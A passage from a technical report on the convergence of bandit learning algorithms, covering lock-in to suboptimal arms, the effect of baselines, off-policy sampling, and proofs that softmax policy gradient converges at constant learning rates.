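The timing of the successes changes the actual value only by a constant factor, which differs from run to run. The committal rate is therefore C r(wrong). The sum over n is finite, and the streak can last forever, exactly when this rate is above 1.

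The threshold for C depends only on the wrong arm's success probability, and it is lower when that arm succeeds more often. If the wrong arm succeeds 40% of the time, any C up to 2.5 is safe, but at 90% the limit is 1.11. C = 1 is always safe, since no success probability is above 1.

Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, are always fallible if the wrong arm ever succeeds. Steps that shrink much faster, such as 1/n², have a finite sum, so the learner can stop moving before it has settled on an arm. On the boundary, where γ_n is close to 1/(r(wrong)n), the outcome can depend on logarithmic corrections. Lamberton and colleagues construct two step sequences that both approach this value, one fallible and one infallible. The test separates them just as it separates 1/(t ln t) from 1/(t (ln t)²).

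Ruling out an endless streak of the worse arm is not enough, because the learner might keep sampling the better arm more and more rarely while that arm's probability tends to zero. To exclude this case, Lamberton and colleagues compare runs that use the same random numbers. In these runs, raising an arm's success probability never lowers the learner's probability of choosing it at any step, so it is enough to show that this probability does not tend to zero when the other arm is *equally* good.

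The simplest case of equal arms is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one black and one red ball, and at each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The black share follows the reward-inaction rule for two arms that always succeed, with a step size of 1/(n + 2) at the nth draw. In this case, one step in the proof shows that when the urn holds m black balls, the chance that the black share converges to zero is at most 1/m. Black keeps coming up, so m grows without limit and the chance goes to zero. The share converges to a random value strictly between 0 and 1. If the arms differ, the learner has to settle on one arm, and because the wrong one is ruled out, it settles on the best.

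*On ergodic two-armed bandits* (Tarrès and Vandekerkhove, 2012) extends the result to payoffs that need not be independent, as long as each arm's average payoff converges in a suitable way.

Infallible steps can still be so slow that the learner is, for practical purposes, temporarily locked in. On the average update, the odds in favour of the better arm grow like e^(ΔΓ), where Δ is the reward gap and Γ is the sum of the steps so far. With γ_n = 1/(n + 1), that sum is about ln n, so after n steps the odds have grown by a factor of about n^Δ. A learner that starts with the better arm at 1%, or odds of 99 to 1 against, needs roughly 99^2.5, or about 100,000 steps, to get back to even odds if the reward gap is 0.4, and about 10²⁰ steps if the gap is 0.1.

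### A policy gradient on the probabilities

Denisov and Walton (2020), in *Regret Analysis of a Markov Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-arm Bandits*, found a way to keep the step size constant over time. Their algorithm, SAMBA (Stochastic Approximation Markov Bandit Algorithm), takes gradient steps directly on the probabilities, without logits. They seem to have developed it separately from the older work, since the journal version cites none of the learning automata papers discussed above.

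SAMBA starts from equal probabilities and treats the arm with the highest current probability as the leader. With a learning rate α between 0 and 1, and rewards of 0 or 1, each step goes as follows:

- if the learner samples the leader and it succeeds, every other arm's probability π(a) falls by απ(a)²/π(leader);
- if the learner samples another arm and it succeeds, that arm's probability rises by the factor 1 + α;
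- after a failure, nothing changes.

The leader gets the remaining probability. Because of the square, each success of the leader reduces a neglected arm's probability p by a fraction of about αp, whereas reward-inaction would reduce it by the fixed fraction γ. So 1/p grows by about α per success, and p shrinks like 1/t. The committal rate is 1, as for the plain softmax gradient, and no streak on a wrong arm can last forever, for any α.

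That is still not enough. Consider a wrong leader and a best arm whose probability p is tiny, and follow 1/p. The leader's successes raise it by about α r(wrong) per step. On the rare steps when the learner samples the best arm and it succeeds, 1/p falls by the fraction α/(1 + α), which averages out to αr(best)/(1 + α) per step. The best arm recovers on this measure if the second number is larger, that is, if (1 + α)r(wrong) < r(best). The second-best arm is the hardest to displace, so the condition for all wrong arms is

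α < Δ/(r(best) − Δ).

Denisov and Walton prove that, under this condition, the probability of the best of the K arms goes to 1 with certainty and the regret after T steps is at most

(K/(αΔ)) ln T + Q,

where Q is a finite constant. The condition depends on the level of the rewards as well as on the gap. For arms that succeed 90% and 80% of the time, α has to be below 0.125, while for 20% and 10% any α below 1 will do.

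Some form of this requirement is necessary. In simulations with nine arms whose success probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the algorithm behaved as the theorem predicts when α was 0.1 or smaller. With α = 0.5 it usually found the best arm, but Denisov and Walton show a run in which it converged to the arm with success probability 0.8.

A rough calculation explains that run. When the best arm's probability p is small, the leader's successes raise ln(1/p) by about α r(wrong)p per step, and the best arm's successes lower it by r(best) ln(1 + α)p. With α = 0.5 these rates are 0.40p and 0.365p, so p tends to shrink even though the learner never stops sampling the best arm. The infinite-product test cannot detect this kind of convergence to a wrong arm, because it happens without an unbroken streak. With α = 0.1 the rates are 0.080p and 0.086p, and the best arm recovers. The rates are equal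 at α of about 0.26, about twice the theorem's limit of 0.125. Between those two values of α, the learner returns from the 0.8 corner, but the expected time to return is infinite because 1/p still rises on average.

Choosing α by the theorem requires knowing the gap. Denisov and Walton avoid this by letting α shrink with the arm's own probability:

α(p) = β/ln(e − ln p), with β at most 1.

As a neglected arm's probability falls, α eventually drops below any threshold. The drawback is an extra factor of ln(e + ln T) in the regret bound, but this factor stays below 8 for runs of up to 10^1000 steps.

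Both bounds include the constant Q, the expected number of steps on which the best arm's probability is at most one half. Q therefore includes all the time the learner spends near a wrong corner. Denisov and Walton prove that Q is finite but do not estimate it, so an algorithm can have logarithmic regret and still spend an entire training run on the wrong arm.

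## How baselines and off-policy sampling change commitment

When rewards are never negative, natural policy gradient (NPG) without a baseline, the reward-inaction rule and SAMBA can raise a sampled arm's probability but not lower it, however poor the arm is. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged but determines which rewards raise the sampled arm's probability and which lower it, and so whether repeatedly sampling an arm makes it more or less likely to be sampled again.

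### Rewards above and below the baseline

With a baseline b, NPG moves the logit of the sampled arm A by

η(R − b)/π(A)

and leaves the other logits alone. If the reward is above b, the learner becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, whether or not a better arm exists. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the reward is below b, the learner becomes less likely to repeat it and the other arms gain, which they call non-committal behaviour. Lowering the baseline puts more rewards above it, so a low baseline makes the learner commit early and a high one keeps it moving between arms.

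The table shows how NPG changes the incumbent's logit lead in the two-armed example. The incumbent gives a reward of 0.5 and has probability 0.99, and the better arm gives a reward of 1 and has probability 0.01.

| Baseline | Incumbent comes up (99% of steps) | Better arm comes up (1% of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | +0.505η | −100η |
| b = 0.505, the policy's mean reward | −0.005η | −49.5η |
| b = 0.75, between the two rewards | −0.253η | −25η |
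| b = 1.5, above both rewards | −1.01η | +50η |

The average change is −0.5η in every row, which is η times the reward gap. The rows differ in the effect of the 99 steps out of 100 on which the learner samples the incumbent. Each of those steps makes the better arm less likely to be sampled when b = 0 and more likely when b = 0.75. With b = 0.75 and η = 1, about sixteen samples of the incumbent make the two arms equally likely, even if the learner never samples the better arm. With b = 1.5, each sample of the incumbent reduces its probability even more, but sampling the better arm now reduces that arm's probability too, so the learner cannot settle on either arm.

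### A negative baseline with two arms

Chung and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that a learner can commit permanently to the worse arm of a bandit with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, for any step size η and any fixed baseline b < 0. Without a baseline, sampling the zero-reward arm would change nothing. With a negative baseline, the arm's reward is above the baseline, so each sample raises its lead over the better arm by at least η|b|. During an unbroken streak of such samples, the better arm's probability falls exponentially, so by the infinite-product test the streak can last forever.

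The proposition also gives a lower bound for starts at which the better arm is no more likely than the wrong one. Write x for the better arm's starting odds (its probability divided by the wrong arm's) and s for η|b|. The printed bound is

P(wrong arm forever) ≥ (1 − x)(1 − xe^(−s))^(1/s).

This is slightly too high. The proof replaces a sum over steps 1, 2, 3 and so on with an integral that starts at 1, but because the terms shrink, the integral has to start at 0 to be at least as large as the sum. With that change the bound becomes

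(1 − x)^(1 + 1/s).

The correction hardly matters in practice. If the better arm starts at 1% and s = 0.1, the printed formula gives 90.3%, the corrected one 89.4%, and a direct calculation of the streak 90.0%. Both formulas give an uninformative zero at an even start, although the proposition still guarantees a positive probability there. The corrected bound rises with s, so larger steps and more negative baselines both raise it. Since each run that is stuck forever loses 1 per step, the average regret grows linearly.

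Simulations of this bandit with b = −1 ran NPG 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. As the step size rose, the share of runs that ended on the wrong arm rose from 5% to 14% and then 22%. Runs with larger steps also settled sooner. A baseline of −1 in effect turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so with η = 1 and an even start this would be the same problem as the earlier NPG example, where about 42% of runs end on the wrong arm.

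A fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 removes the problem here. Sampling the better arm then raises its probability, and sampling the wrong arm lowers its probability, so every update favours the better arm.

### Equal variance, opposite outcomes

Researchers usually subtract a baseline b to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Chung and colleagues devised a way to separate that effect from the baseline's effect on commitment. The variance is a quadratic function of b, with its minimum at a value b* that depends on the current policy. The baselines b* + ε and b* − ε therefore give the same variance, so any difference in their effects must have another cause.

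In the two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, let p be the better arm's probability. Then b* = 1 − p, and with b = 1 − p + ε the better arm's lead changes as follows:

- when the better arm comes up, by η(1 − ε/p);
- when the wrong arm comes up, by η(1 + ε/(1 − p)).

With ε = 0, both changes equal η, so the variance is zero and the learner moves straight to the better arm. Their Proposition 2 covers other values of ε.

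For ε below −1, the learner can lock in to the wrong arm permanently, because each sample of that arm moves the policy toward the wrong corner by at least a fixed amount. The same happens with a negative constant baseline.

For ε between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better arm in probability, but its path depends on the sign of ε. With ε = −0.5, sampling the wrong arm changes the better arm's lead by η(1 − 0.5/(1 − p)). This is positive while p is below one half, so these samples help a policy that strongly favours the wrong arm. At p = 0.99 and η = 1, however, a single sample of the wrong arm lowers the lead by 49, and the learner needs about 90 steps to recover. This can happen many times before the policy settles on the better arm. With ε = +0.5, sampling the wrong arm always raises the lead, and sampling the better arm does too once p exceeds one half, so from then on the policy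 improves on every step.

For ε of 1 or more, sampling the better arm always lowers its lead. The lead still exceeds any given level at some point, but it may not stay above that level.

In simulations with ε = −1, regret grew linearly and some runs seemed to be stuck at the wrong arm, but an attempt to prove convergence to that arm failed. The infinite-product test suggests that it failed because the learner eventually settles on the better arm. Each sample of the wrong arm raises that arm's lead by only ηp/(1 − p), where p is the better arm's probability, so the increase shrinks along with p. During a streak of such samples, 1/p grows by about η per step. The sum of p over an endless streak would therefore be infinite, so the streak must end. The better arm's lead then jumps by at least 2η, and by far more if p was small, which gives the learner a new chance of staying with that arm for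 good. That chance never drops below some fixed positive value, so the learner eventually does stay.

The lock-in is temporary at ε = −1, but it can last longer than any simulation could run. For example, if the learner draws the wrong arm when p = 0.99, with η = 1, the better arm's lead falls by 99 and its probability drops to about 10⁻⁴¹.

### A bandit where the least noisy baseline fails

With two arms, the baseline that minimises variance is also the ideal one. Chung and colleagues used a three-armed bandit with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 to show that this is a coincidence. They started NPG from a policy with about 88% on the arm worth 0, 12% on the arm worth 0.7 and 0.6% on the best arm, and ran it 15 times for each baseline with η = 0.025.

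With the baseline at b* − 0.5, where b* is the baseline that minimises the variance, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the 0.7 arm. With b* + 0.5, which gives exactly the same variance, every run reached the best arm, though more slowly. With b*, some runs again ended on the 0.7 arm. With the policy's own mean reward as the baseline, which doesn't minimise the variance, every run reached the best arm, also slowly.

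Repeating the experiment with 40 runs gave the same pattern, and starting closer to the best arm made failures rarer. When the policy started uniform, b* and the mean reward both did very well, and only the low baseline left some runs on a wrong arm. Fifteen or forty runs are too few to estimate failure rates precisely, but the ordering of the baselines by height was consistent. Their Theorem 1 confirms the central result that, in this bandit, NPG with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a wrong arm, while a baseline with larger variance makes it certain to reach the best one.

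The failure comes from how b* weights the rewards. For the natural gradient in its usual form, b* is an average of all the rewards in which arm a has weight 1/π(a), so rare arms dominate. Suppose the 0.7 arm has probability 0.98 and the other two arms, with rewards 1 and 0, have probability 0.01 each. Then b* is about 0.50. The 0.7 arm's reward is 0.2 above that, so its logit rises by about 0.2η each time the learner samples it. As the other arms get rarer, b* stays near 0.5 and these steps don't shrink, so the learner keeps committing to the 0.7 arm even though b* minimizes the variance of the updates.

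In the same situation, the policy's mean reward is 0.696. Using it as the baseline raises the incumbent's logit by only about 0.004η, because the incumbent's reward is 0.004 higher. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 would lower the incumbent's logit. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline and prove that learning with it converges to the best arm with probability 1. They conclude that a baseline should be judged by whether it makes adjusted rewards positive for good actions and negative for bad ones. They also note a resemblance to the cross-entropy method, which reinforces only the highest-scoring attempts.

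They also offer a reason why the mean reward works well in practice as a baseline. It exceeds b* whenever high-reward arms have small gradients, which tends to be true once a policy prefers good arms. It can also fall below b*. In the bandit with rewards 1 and 0, near the wrong corner, b* is close to 1 and the mean reward is close to 0. The mean reward is still safe there, but for a different reason.

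### The plain gradient and larger environments

For the plain softmax gradient, Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline delays learning but does not stop it permanently. They prove that with two arms and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the plain method converges to the better arm whatever the baseline, as long as rewards and baseline are bounded. But in the three-armed bandit with η = 0.5, some runs with the low baseline had still not reached the best arm when training ended, even when all three arms started with equal probability. When the two wrong arms each started with a probability of 48.7%, a few runs with b* also failed to reach it. Under the definitions in this report, these runs show temporary lock-in.

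They then tried problems with many states. In a 10 × 10 grid of four connected rooms, the agent starts in one room. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lie in the two adjacent rooms, and a goal worth 1 lies in the furthest. An agent that commits too soon will settle for a nearby goal. They used NPG with exact action values and averaged over 50 runs. With lower baselines, the agent's choices became deterministic sooner and it earned less. At ε = −1, it settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more but never quite reached the optimum.

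The evidence is weaker for the plain gradient in these environments. In the four rooms, equal and opposite shifts of the baseline initially made little difference to it, but with shifts scaled to the size of the updates, higher baselines increased exploration and lowered the reward. In a smaller 5 × 5 grid, learners with negative baselines learned faster and sometimes settled on the nearer goal, worth 0.8, instead of the farther one, worth 1. Large enough positive baselines also hurt performance. The effect has the same direction as in the bandit, but raising the baseline does not always improve performance.

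### The policy's own mean reward as a baseline

The policy's mean reward r̄, also called the value function or state value, is the standard baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* explains why it prevents NPG from locking in permanently. Variance cannot be the explanation, because the baseline only replaces r(a)² with (r(a) − r̄)² in the terms divided by π(a), so the variance stays unbounded.

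The baseline acts instead through the size of the steps in a streak. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner keeps sampling a wrong arm a. The reward of a differs from r̄ only because of the other arms, and the difference is

r(a) − r̄ = Σ_c π(c)(r(a) − r(c)),

with the sum over all arms c other than a. This is at most 1 − π(a). So as the policy approaches the corner, r̄ approaches r(a) and the steps fade. The paper proves that 1 − π(a) shrinks no faster than 1/t along the streak, which brings the committal rate of NPG down to at most 1 and rules out an endless streak. If r̄ is already above r(a), as it always is when the other arms are better on average, sampling a lowers it.

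With noiseless rewards, an arm gains probability when the learner samples it and its reward is above r̄, and loses probability when its reward is below r̄. Either way, r̄ rises or stays the same on every step of every run, for any constant learning rate. Since r̄ cannot exceed the best reward, it converges. It does not converge to a wrong arm's reward. The learner cannot sample only one wrong arm forever, so it keeps sampling the best arm, and when that arm is rare, each sample of it has a very large effect (49.5η in the example with the better arm at 1%). Such a jump lifts r̄ above the incumbent's reward. Since r̄ never falls, the incumbent then loses probability every time the learner samples it.

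Noise spoils this neat picture. A poor arm with probability 0.01 that happens to pay well once would get the same enormous boost. To deal with that, the theorem for noisy rewards uses a learning rate that depends on the arm sampled,

η = π(a)|r(a) − r̄| / (8R_max²),

where R_max is a bound on the size of any reward. Substituting it into the update gives a change in the sampled arm's logit of

|r(a) − r̄|(R − r̄) / (8R_max²).

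The division by π(a) cancels, so the update is much closer to the plain softmax gradient than to NPG, and its steps are bounded even though the natural gradient estimate is not. The claim that NPG can succeed with unbounded variance therefore holds in full only without noise, because in the noisy theorem the learning rate keeps the unbounded part out of the logit updates.

The learning rate and the baseline also use the true mean rewards, which a learner doesn't have. If it did, it could just pick the best arm. The paper leaves open what happens with estimated baselines. In practice, training always uses an estimate, such as a running average of past rewards or, for language models, the mean reward of a group of sampled responses. An estimate that lags behind a rising r̄ will be too low, which pushes the learner toward commitment.

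The guarantee still allows slow convergence. The expected shortfall after t steps is at most a constant divided by t, but the constant grows like 1/E[c²], where c is the lowest probability the best arm reaches at any time in the run. If c is typically around one in ten thousand, the constant includes a factor of about a hundred million.

One simulation of this kind has twenty arms. The best has a mean reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, and each reward is 3 above or 3 below its mean with equal chance. The learner starts with an 89% probability of choosing the second-best arm and a 0.6% probability of choosing the best. Its expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million steps before rising to 0.97. The average update can explain a plateau of this length without noise. Once the learner has mostly stopped choosing the weak arms, the inverse of the best arm's probability is about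 150, and the average update reduces it by about 0.00002 per step, so the climb should take more than seven million steps. An experiment with 85 states arranged in a tree had a plateau of about seven million steps.

### The oracle baseline

Mei and colleagues call a gap baseline an oracle baseline because a learner needs outside information to choose it. With this baseline, NPG can commit only to the best arm, so its fast commitment does no harm.

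The smaller the gap between the rewards, the more precisely b has to be chosen. For rewards of 1 and 0.7, b can fall anywhere in an interval of width 0.3, but for 0.97 and 0.95 the interval is only 0.02 wide. If b is too high, the policy never settles, which is easy to see during the run, whereas if b is too low, the policy may settle on a suboptimal arm while the run looks like a success. This is a practical reason to err on the high side when the best achievable reward is unknown, although a high baseline still has to be lowered before the learner can settle.

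### Sampling from a different policy

A baseline changes what the learner does with its samples. Off-policy sampling changes which samples it gets. The learner draws its actions from a behaviour policy μ instead of from π and divides by μ(A) in the update, a correction called importance sampling:

the sampled arm's logit changes by η(R − b)/μ(A).

The average change in the logit of arm a is still η(r(a) − b), so the best arm's lead over any other grows on average by at least ηΔ per step, whatever the current π. The difficulty is the noise. If μ gives every arm at least probability ε_t at step t, one update can be as large as a constant times η/ε_t, and after t steps the random part of the lead is at most of the order of √t/ε_t. The steady part is of the order of t. The steady part wins if

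tε_t² → ∞.

Chung and colleagues prove that under this condition the policy π converges in probability to the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided the noisy rewards are bounded and the best arm is unique. A constant floor meets the condition, as does one that falls like t^(−0.4), but a floor that falls like 1/√t or faster does not. NPG sampling from its own policy fails the condition by a wide margin, because its smallest probability falls exponentially along a streak.

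The condition is stronger than needed to prevent endless streaks. A floor that falls like 1/t already guarantees that every arm is sampled infinitely often, because its sum is infinite. The proof uses the extra margin to control the large importance-weighted updates, but does not show that the margin is necessary.

A simple way to build the floor is to mix π with uniform choice:

μ(a) = (1 − γ)π(a) + γ/K.

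This gives EXP3, a well-known bandit algorithm. With two arms and γ = 0.1, each arm has probability at least 0.05, so the chance of not sampling the better arm in 100 consecutive draws is at most 0.6%, however strongly π prefers the other arm. Mixing also limits each step, in this case to 20 times η(R − b). Chung and colleagues compared the variance of the plain gradient with and without such a mixture on a three-armed bandit. Half-uniform sampling made the estimates noisier when π was near uniform and much less noisy near the corners, where learners get stuck.

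This lowers the learner's reward. With a constant γ, the learner picks random arms on a fraction γ of its steps throughout training, so its regret grows linearly even after π is nearly perfect. Letting the floor fall like t^(−0.4) reduces the loss over T steps to the order of T^0.6, which is still far more than the logarithmic regret of a good bandit algorithm. Importance sampling also has a reputation for instability in reinforcement learning, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

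With many actions, exploring through a probability floor becomes too slow to be practical. The floor on each arm's probability can never exceed 1/K, and with a thousand arms and γ = 0.1 the learner samples a neglected arm about once in 10,000 steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the means differ by 0.1, the learner needs at least 25 samples of an arm to begin to see the difference, which takes about 250,000 steps. An action made up of twenty yes-or-no choices already amounts to about a million arms. Mei and colleagues call such a floor impractical for large state and action spaces and impossible for infinite ones. They also point out that on-policy methods are simpler and that PPO, which samples on-policy, has produced striking results, including a robot hand that learned to manipulate objects.

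An entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its policy spread out, is a simpler alternative to the floor because it needs no separate behaviour policy. It keeps the learner from committing fully to a wrong action, but Chung and colleagues note that it also keeps the learner from committing fully to the right one.

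## Why the plain softmax gradient eventually recovers

The plain softmax gradient avoids permanent lock-in without a special baseline or a separate behaviour policy. *Small steps no more* proves that with any constant learning rate η, however large, the probability of choosing the best arm goes to 1 almost surely (with probability 1). The infinite-product test only rules out an endless streak on one wrong arm when rewards are positive and noise-free. It doesn't rule out a learner that alternates between two wrong arms forever, or one that samples the best arm more and more rarely, as SAMBA can when its learning rate is too large.

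The theorem allows noisy rewards of either sign, provided they lie between −R_max and R_max. It assumes that no two arms have the same mean reward, that η stays constant, and that each arm has its own logit. The starting logits can be any finite numbers.

### The logit of a neglected arm stays finite

The proof separates the arms that the learner samples finitely often from those it samples infinitely often. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, the learner samples arm a infinitely often exactly when the sum π_1(a) + π_2(a) + … is infinite. The lemma holds even though each probability depends on everything that happened before, so it covers runs in which the learner switches between arms and the rewards are noisy.

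Suppose the learner samples arm a only finitely often. A step on which a comes up moves its logit by at most ηR_max, and any other step moves it by at most ηπ(a)R_max. The total movement is therefore at most

ηR_max × (number of samples of a + sum of the probabilities of a).

The arm is sampled finitely many times by assumption, and by the lemma the sum of its probabilities is finite too. With η = 1 and R_max = 1, the logit of an arm that was sampled five times and whose probabilities sum to 8 has moved by at most 13. Each sample of another arm changes a rare arm's logit by an amount scaled by π(a), so these changes cannot drive the logit to minus infinity.

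### No arm can keep the learner to itself

Suppose the learner samples every arm except i only finitely often. The logits of the other arms then stay bounded. Each sample of i moves its own logit by at most η(1 − π(i))R_max, where 1 − π(i) is the combined probability of the other arms. This probability has a finite sum over time, so the logit of i stays bounded too.

But if all the logits stay bounded, every arm's probability stays above some positive constant. Each arm's probabilities then sum to infinity over time, so the learner samples every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, the learner samples at least two arms infinitely often.

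The argument depends on the factor 1 − π(i), which shrinks the incumbent's steps as fast as the probability of trying anything else falls when the policy approaches a corner. Natural policy gradient (NPG) without a baseline lacks this factor, so the incumbent's logit can grow without limit and no contradiction follows. The size of η doesn't matter for the plain gradient because η only multiplies a finite sum.

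The softmax formula alone does not provide this protection. Mei and colleagues give the example of Boltzmann exploration, which estimates each arm's mean reward from past samples and picks arms with probability proportional to exp(η_t × estimate). If η_t is above 2 ln t and a neglected arm's estimate is more than one half below the incumbent's, the neglected arm's probability falls faster than 1/t. The sum of that probability over all rounds is then finite, and the learner may never correct the bad estimate.

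### Drift against noise with two arms

With two arms, the learner samples both infinitely often. It remains to show that the better one wins. If π is the better arm's probability, its logit rises on average by

ηΔπ(1 − π)

per step, and the other arm's logit falls by the same amount.

An upward average isn't enough. A random walk that moves up or down by 1 with equal chance never falls on average, but it eventually drops below any level. Mei and colleagues corrected a mistake in the first version of their 2023 convergence proof by adding a bound on the accumulated noise, and *Small steps no more* uses the same bound.

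Let S be the sum of π(1 − π) over all steps so far. The accumulated drift is exactly ηΔS. The noise is the difference between each actual step and its average, and its variance is at most 10η²R_max²π(1 − π) per step. Noise from different steps partly cancels, so its total grows only like the square root of the accumulated variance, apart from a logarithm:

ηR_max√(S ln S), up to a constant factor.

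Both expressions contain the learning rate η, so it cancels when we compare them. The drift is larger once S is large enough relative to (R_max/Δ)².

S grows without limit. If it converged to a finite value, the total drift and the total noise would both be finite, so the logits would stay bounded. Then π(1 − π) would stay above a positive constant and S would be infinite, which is a contradiction. The better arm's logit therefore goes to infinity, the other's goes to minus infinity, and π goes to 1.

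The factor 1 − π appears in both the drift and the variance, so the noise shrinks along with the signal near a corner. But S hardly grows there. It gains 0.25 per step at an even split, about 0.01 when the better arm has probability 1%, and one millionth when that probability is one in a million. The learning rate cancels from the comparison, but a large one can still greatly slow the growth of S because it gets the policy into a corner sooner.

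### More than two arms

Call an arm recurring if the learner samples it infinitely often. With more than two arms, the two that recur might both be suboptimal. Suppose that the best arm is not recurring, and let w be the recurring arm with the lowest mean reward.

The average change in the logit of w has the same sign as r(w) − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. All the other recurring arms have higher rewards than w, so they raise r̄ and push the logit of w down. Only arms worse than w can push it up. Those arms aren't recurring, so their probabilities have a finite sum and their total upward push is finite. Apart from that push, the logit drifts downward, and the drift outweighs the noise as it does with two arms. The logit of w therefore stays bounded above.

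By assumption, the learner samples the best arm only finitely often, so that arm's logit never falls below some finite level. There is therefore a constant C such that, at every step, the probability of w is at most C times the probability of the best arm. Because w recurs, its probabilities add up to infinity. The best arm's probabilities must then add up to infinity too, so the best arm recurs, which contradicts the assumption.

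The published proof has a small gap here. It assumes that r̄ exceeds r(w) at every sufficiently late step, but the lemma it cites shows only that a recurring arm's probability becomes arbitrarily large relative to a non-recurring arm's at some steps. The fact that the upward pushes have a finite sum fills this gap.

Once we know that the best arm recurs, the remaining arms drop out from the worst upward. The four-armed bandit from the paper's simulations, with mean rewards 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, shows how:

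- The arm worth −0.4 is always below r̄, so its logit drifts down at every step. The best arm's logit drifts up at every step.
- As soon as the best arm is more likely than the −0.4 arm, r̄ exceeds −0.1, and the −0.1 arm starts to fall too.
- Once the best arm's probability is more than that of the −0.1 arm plus three times that of the −0.4 arm, r̄ exceeds 0.05. Then the last rival falls.

The probability of a mediocre arm can rise for a long time before it starts to fall. In this example, the policy may choose the 0.05 arm almost every time before the learner corrects the mistake.

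### What the earlier proof needed

The 2023 proof by Mei and colleagues follows the expected reward instead of the logits. Textbook analysis of stochastic gradient ascent gives an average gain per step of at least

η‖g‖² − (5/2)R_max²η²,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. Near a corner ‖g‖ goes to zero and the second term, the cost of noise, does not. The usual remedy is to shrink η over time. Mei and colleagues show that the remedy is unnecessary, because two quantities in the noise term shrink in proportion to ‖g‖: the curvature of the expected reward and the average squared size of the sampled gradient. The noise term as a whole then shrinks like ‖g‖², as fast as the gain, and a constant η works if it is small enough. Their value is

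η = Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R_max³),

with Δ here the smallest difference between any two arms' means.

With this learning rate, the expected reward never falls on average. It can't exceed R_max, so it converges, the gradient goes to zero and the policy approaches a corner. The proof then rules out the wrong corners by contradiction.

In the four-armed example, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00007. From an even start, the best arm's logit would rise by about 0.0000046 per step at first, so it would need more than 200,000 steps to gain 1. The simulations in *Small steps no more* used learning rates from 1 to 1,000. The formula also requires the gap between the arms, which the learner doesn't know.

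The 2023 argument does not extend to large learning rates, because the expected reward can then fall on average. Suppose two arms have fixed rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy picks the better arm with probability 90%, there is no baseline, and η = 10. If the better arm is sampled, its probability rises to 98.5%. If the other arm is sampled, the better arm's probability drops to 0.1%. The better arm's average probability after the step is 88.7%, down from 90%, but its logit lead rises by 0.9 on average. The lead rises on average for any η, which is why the later proof can track logits and drop the restriction on the learning rate.

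### What happens without the assumptions

The proof assumes **distinct means**. If another recurring arm has exactly the same mean as w, it adds noise to the logit of w without pushing it down, and the comparison of drift with noise fails. The proof therefore doesn't cover ties, though they aren't known to prevent recovery. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the theorem still holds, partly because with exact gradients almost no starting policy ends up split between tied arms. Mei and colleagues also argue from the expected update that when two arms tie and their reward is above r̄, the more likely one gains on the other at every step, so one of them should eventually dominate. If the best arms tie, the reward is the same whichever one dominates.

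The bound on rewards limits the size of each step and is also needed for the noise estimate. The simulations used Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 the chance of a reward outside the interval from −1 to 1 was only about one in a billion. But if rewards were occasionally huge, a single one could move a logit by any amount.

A constant learning rate avoids two problems. Rates with a finite sum stop the learner before it has settled on an arm, as with the reward-inaction rule, and rates that grow too fast bring back permanent lock-in. While the learner keeps pulling a wrong arm with a fixed positive reward, 1/(1 − π) grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates so far, where π is the probability of that arm. If the learning rate η grows like ln t, 1 − π shrinks like 1/(t ln t), whose sum is infinite, so the streak must end. If η grows like (ln t)²,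 the sum is finite and the streak can last forever. *Small steps no more* suggests speeding up the last stage of learning with a rate that grows like ln t, which is close to the limit of what the streak test allows.

This argument assumes that each arm has its own logit. When arms share parameters, sampling one arm can greatly change another's logit, even if that other arm is very rarely sampled, so a neglected arm's logit may not stay finite. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to logits that depend linearly on shared parameters, but only under conditions on the arms' features.

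The theorem covers the update without a baseline. Adding a bounded baseline that depends only on past steps, such as the running average of past rewards, should not change the conclusion, because it does not affect the drift and changes only the constant in the noise estimate. The proof does not extend directly to problems with many states.

### The same result in continuous time

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove a continuous-time version. Their learner updates its logits continuously, and its rewards arrive as a steady stream plus Brownian noise. This approximates a learner that takes very many tiny steps, each with far more noise than signal. The noise is unbounded, and its level can differ between arms. If the arms have distinct means, the policy again converges to the best arm almost surely for any constant learning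 rate.

Their proof follows the odds against the best arm, raised to a small power γ. In the case of two arms whose rewards have the same noise variance σ², this quantity changes on average at a relative rate of

−2γηπ(1 − π)(Δ − γησ²).

With γ = 1, the average odds fall only if η is below Δ/σ². A larger learning rate requires a smaller γ. The odds go to zero exactly when a positive power of them does, so γ can be as small as needed to make the rate negative. With more arms, the proof again eliminates the wrong ones in order, starting with the worst.

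For Δ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and η = 2, the average odds against the best arm rise throughout training, even though the odds go to zero in almost every run. A shrinking share of runs with very large odds drives the average up. Jia and Ouyang therefore caution that their theorem does not bound expected regret at arbitrary learning rates.

They also prove that ordinary step-by-step learning converges with a small learning rate as long as the best arm is unique, even if wrong arms tie. If every reward minus its baseline lies between −1 and 1, a rate of Δ/(2K) is small enough, where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and K is the number of arms. In the four-armed example, this rate is about 0.019, roughly 270 times the 2023 value.

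| Result | Constant learning rate | Can wrong arms tie? | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, 2023 | Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R_max³) | no | bounded |
| *Small steps no more* | any | no | bounded |
| Jia and Ouyang, continuous time | any | no | Brownian noise |
| Jia and Ouyang, separate steps | small, of order Δ/K | yes | bounded, or unbounded with rare large values |

### What "almost surely, in the limit" leaves open

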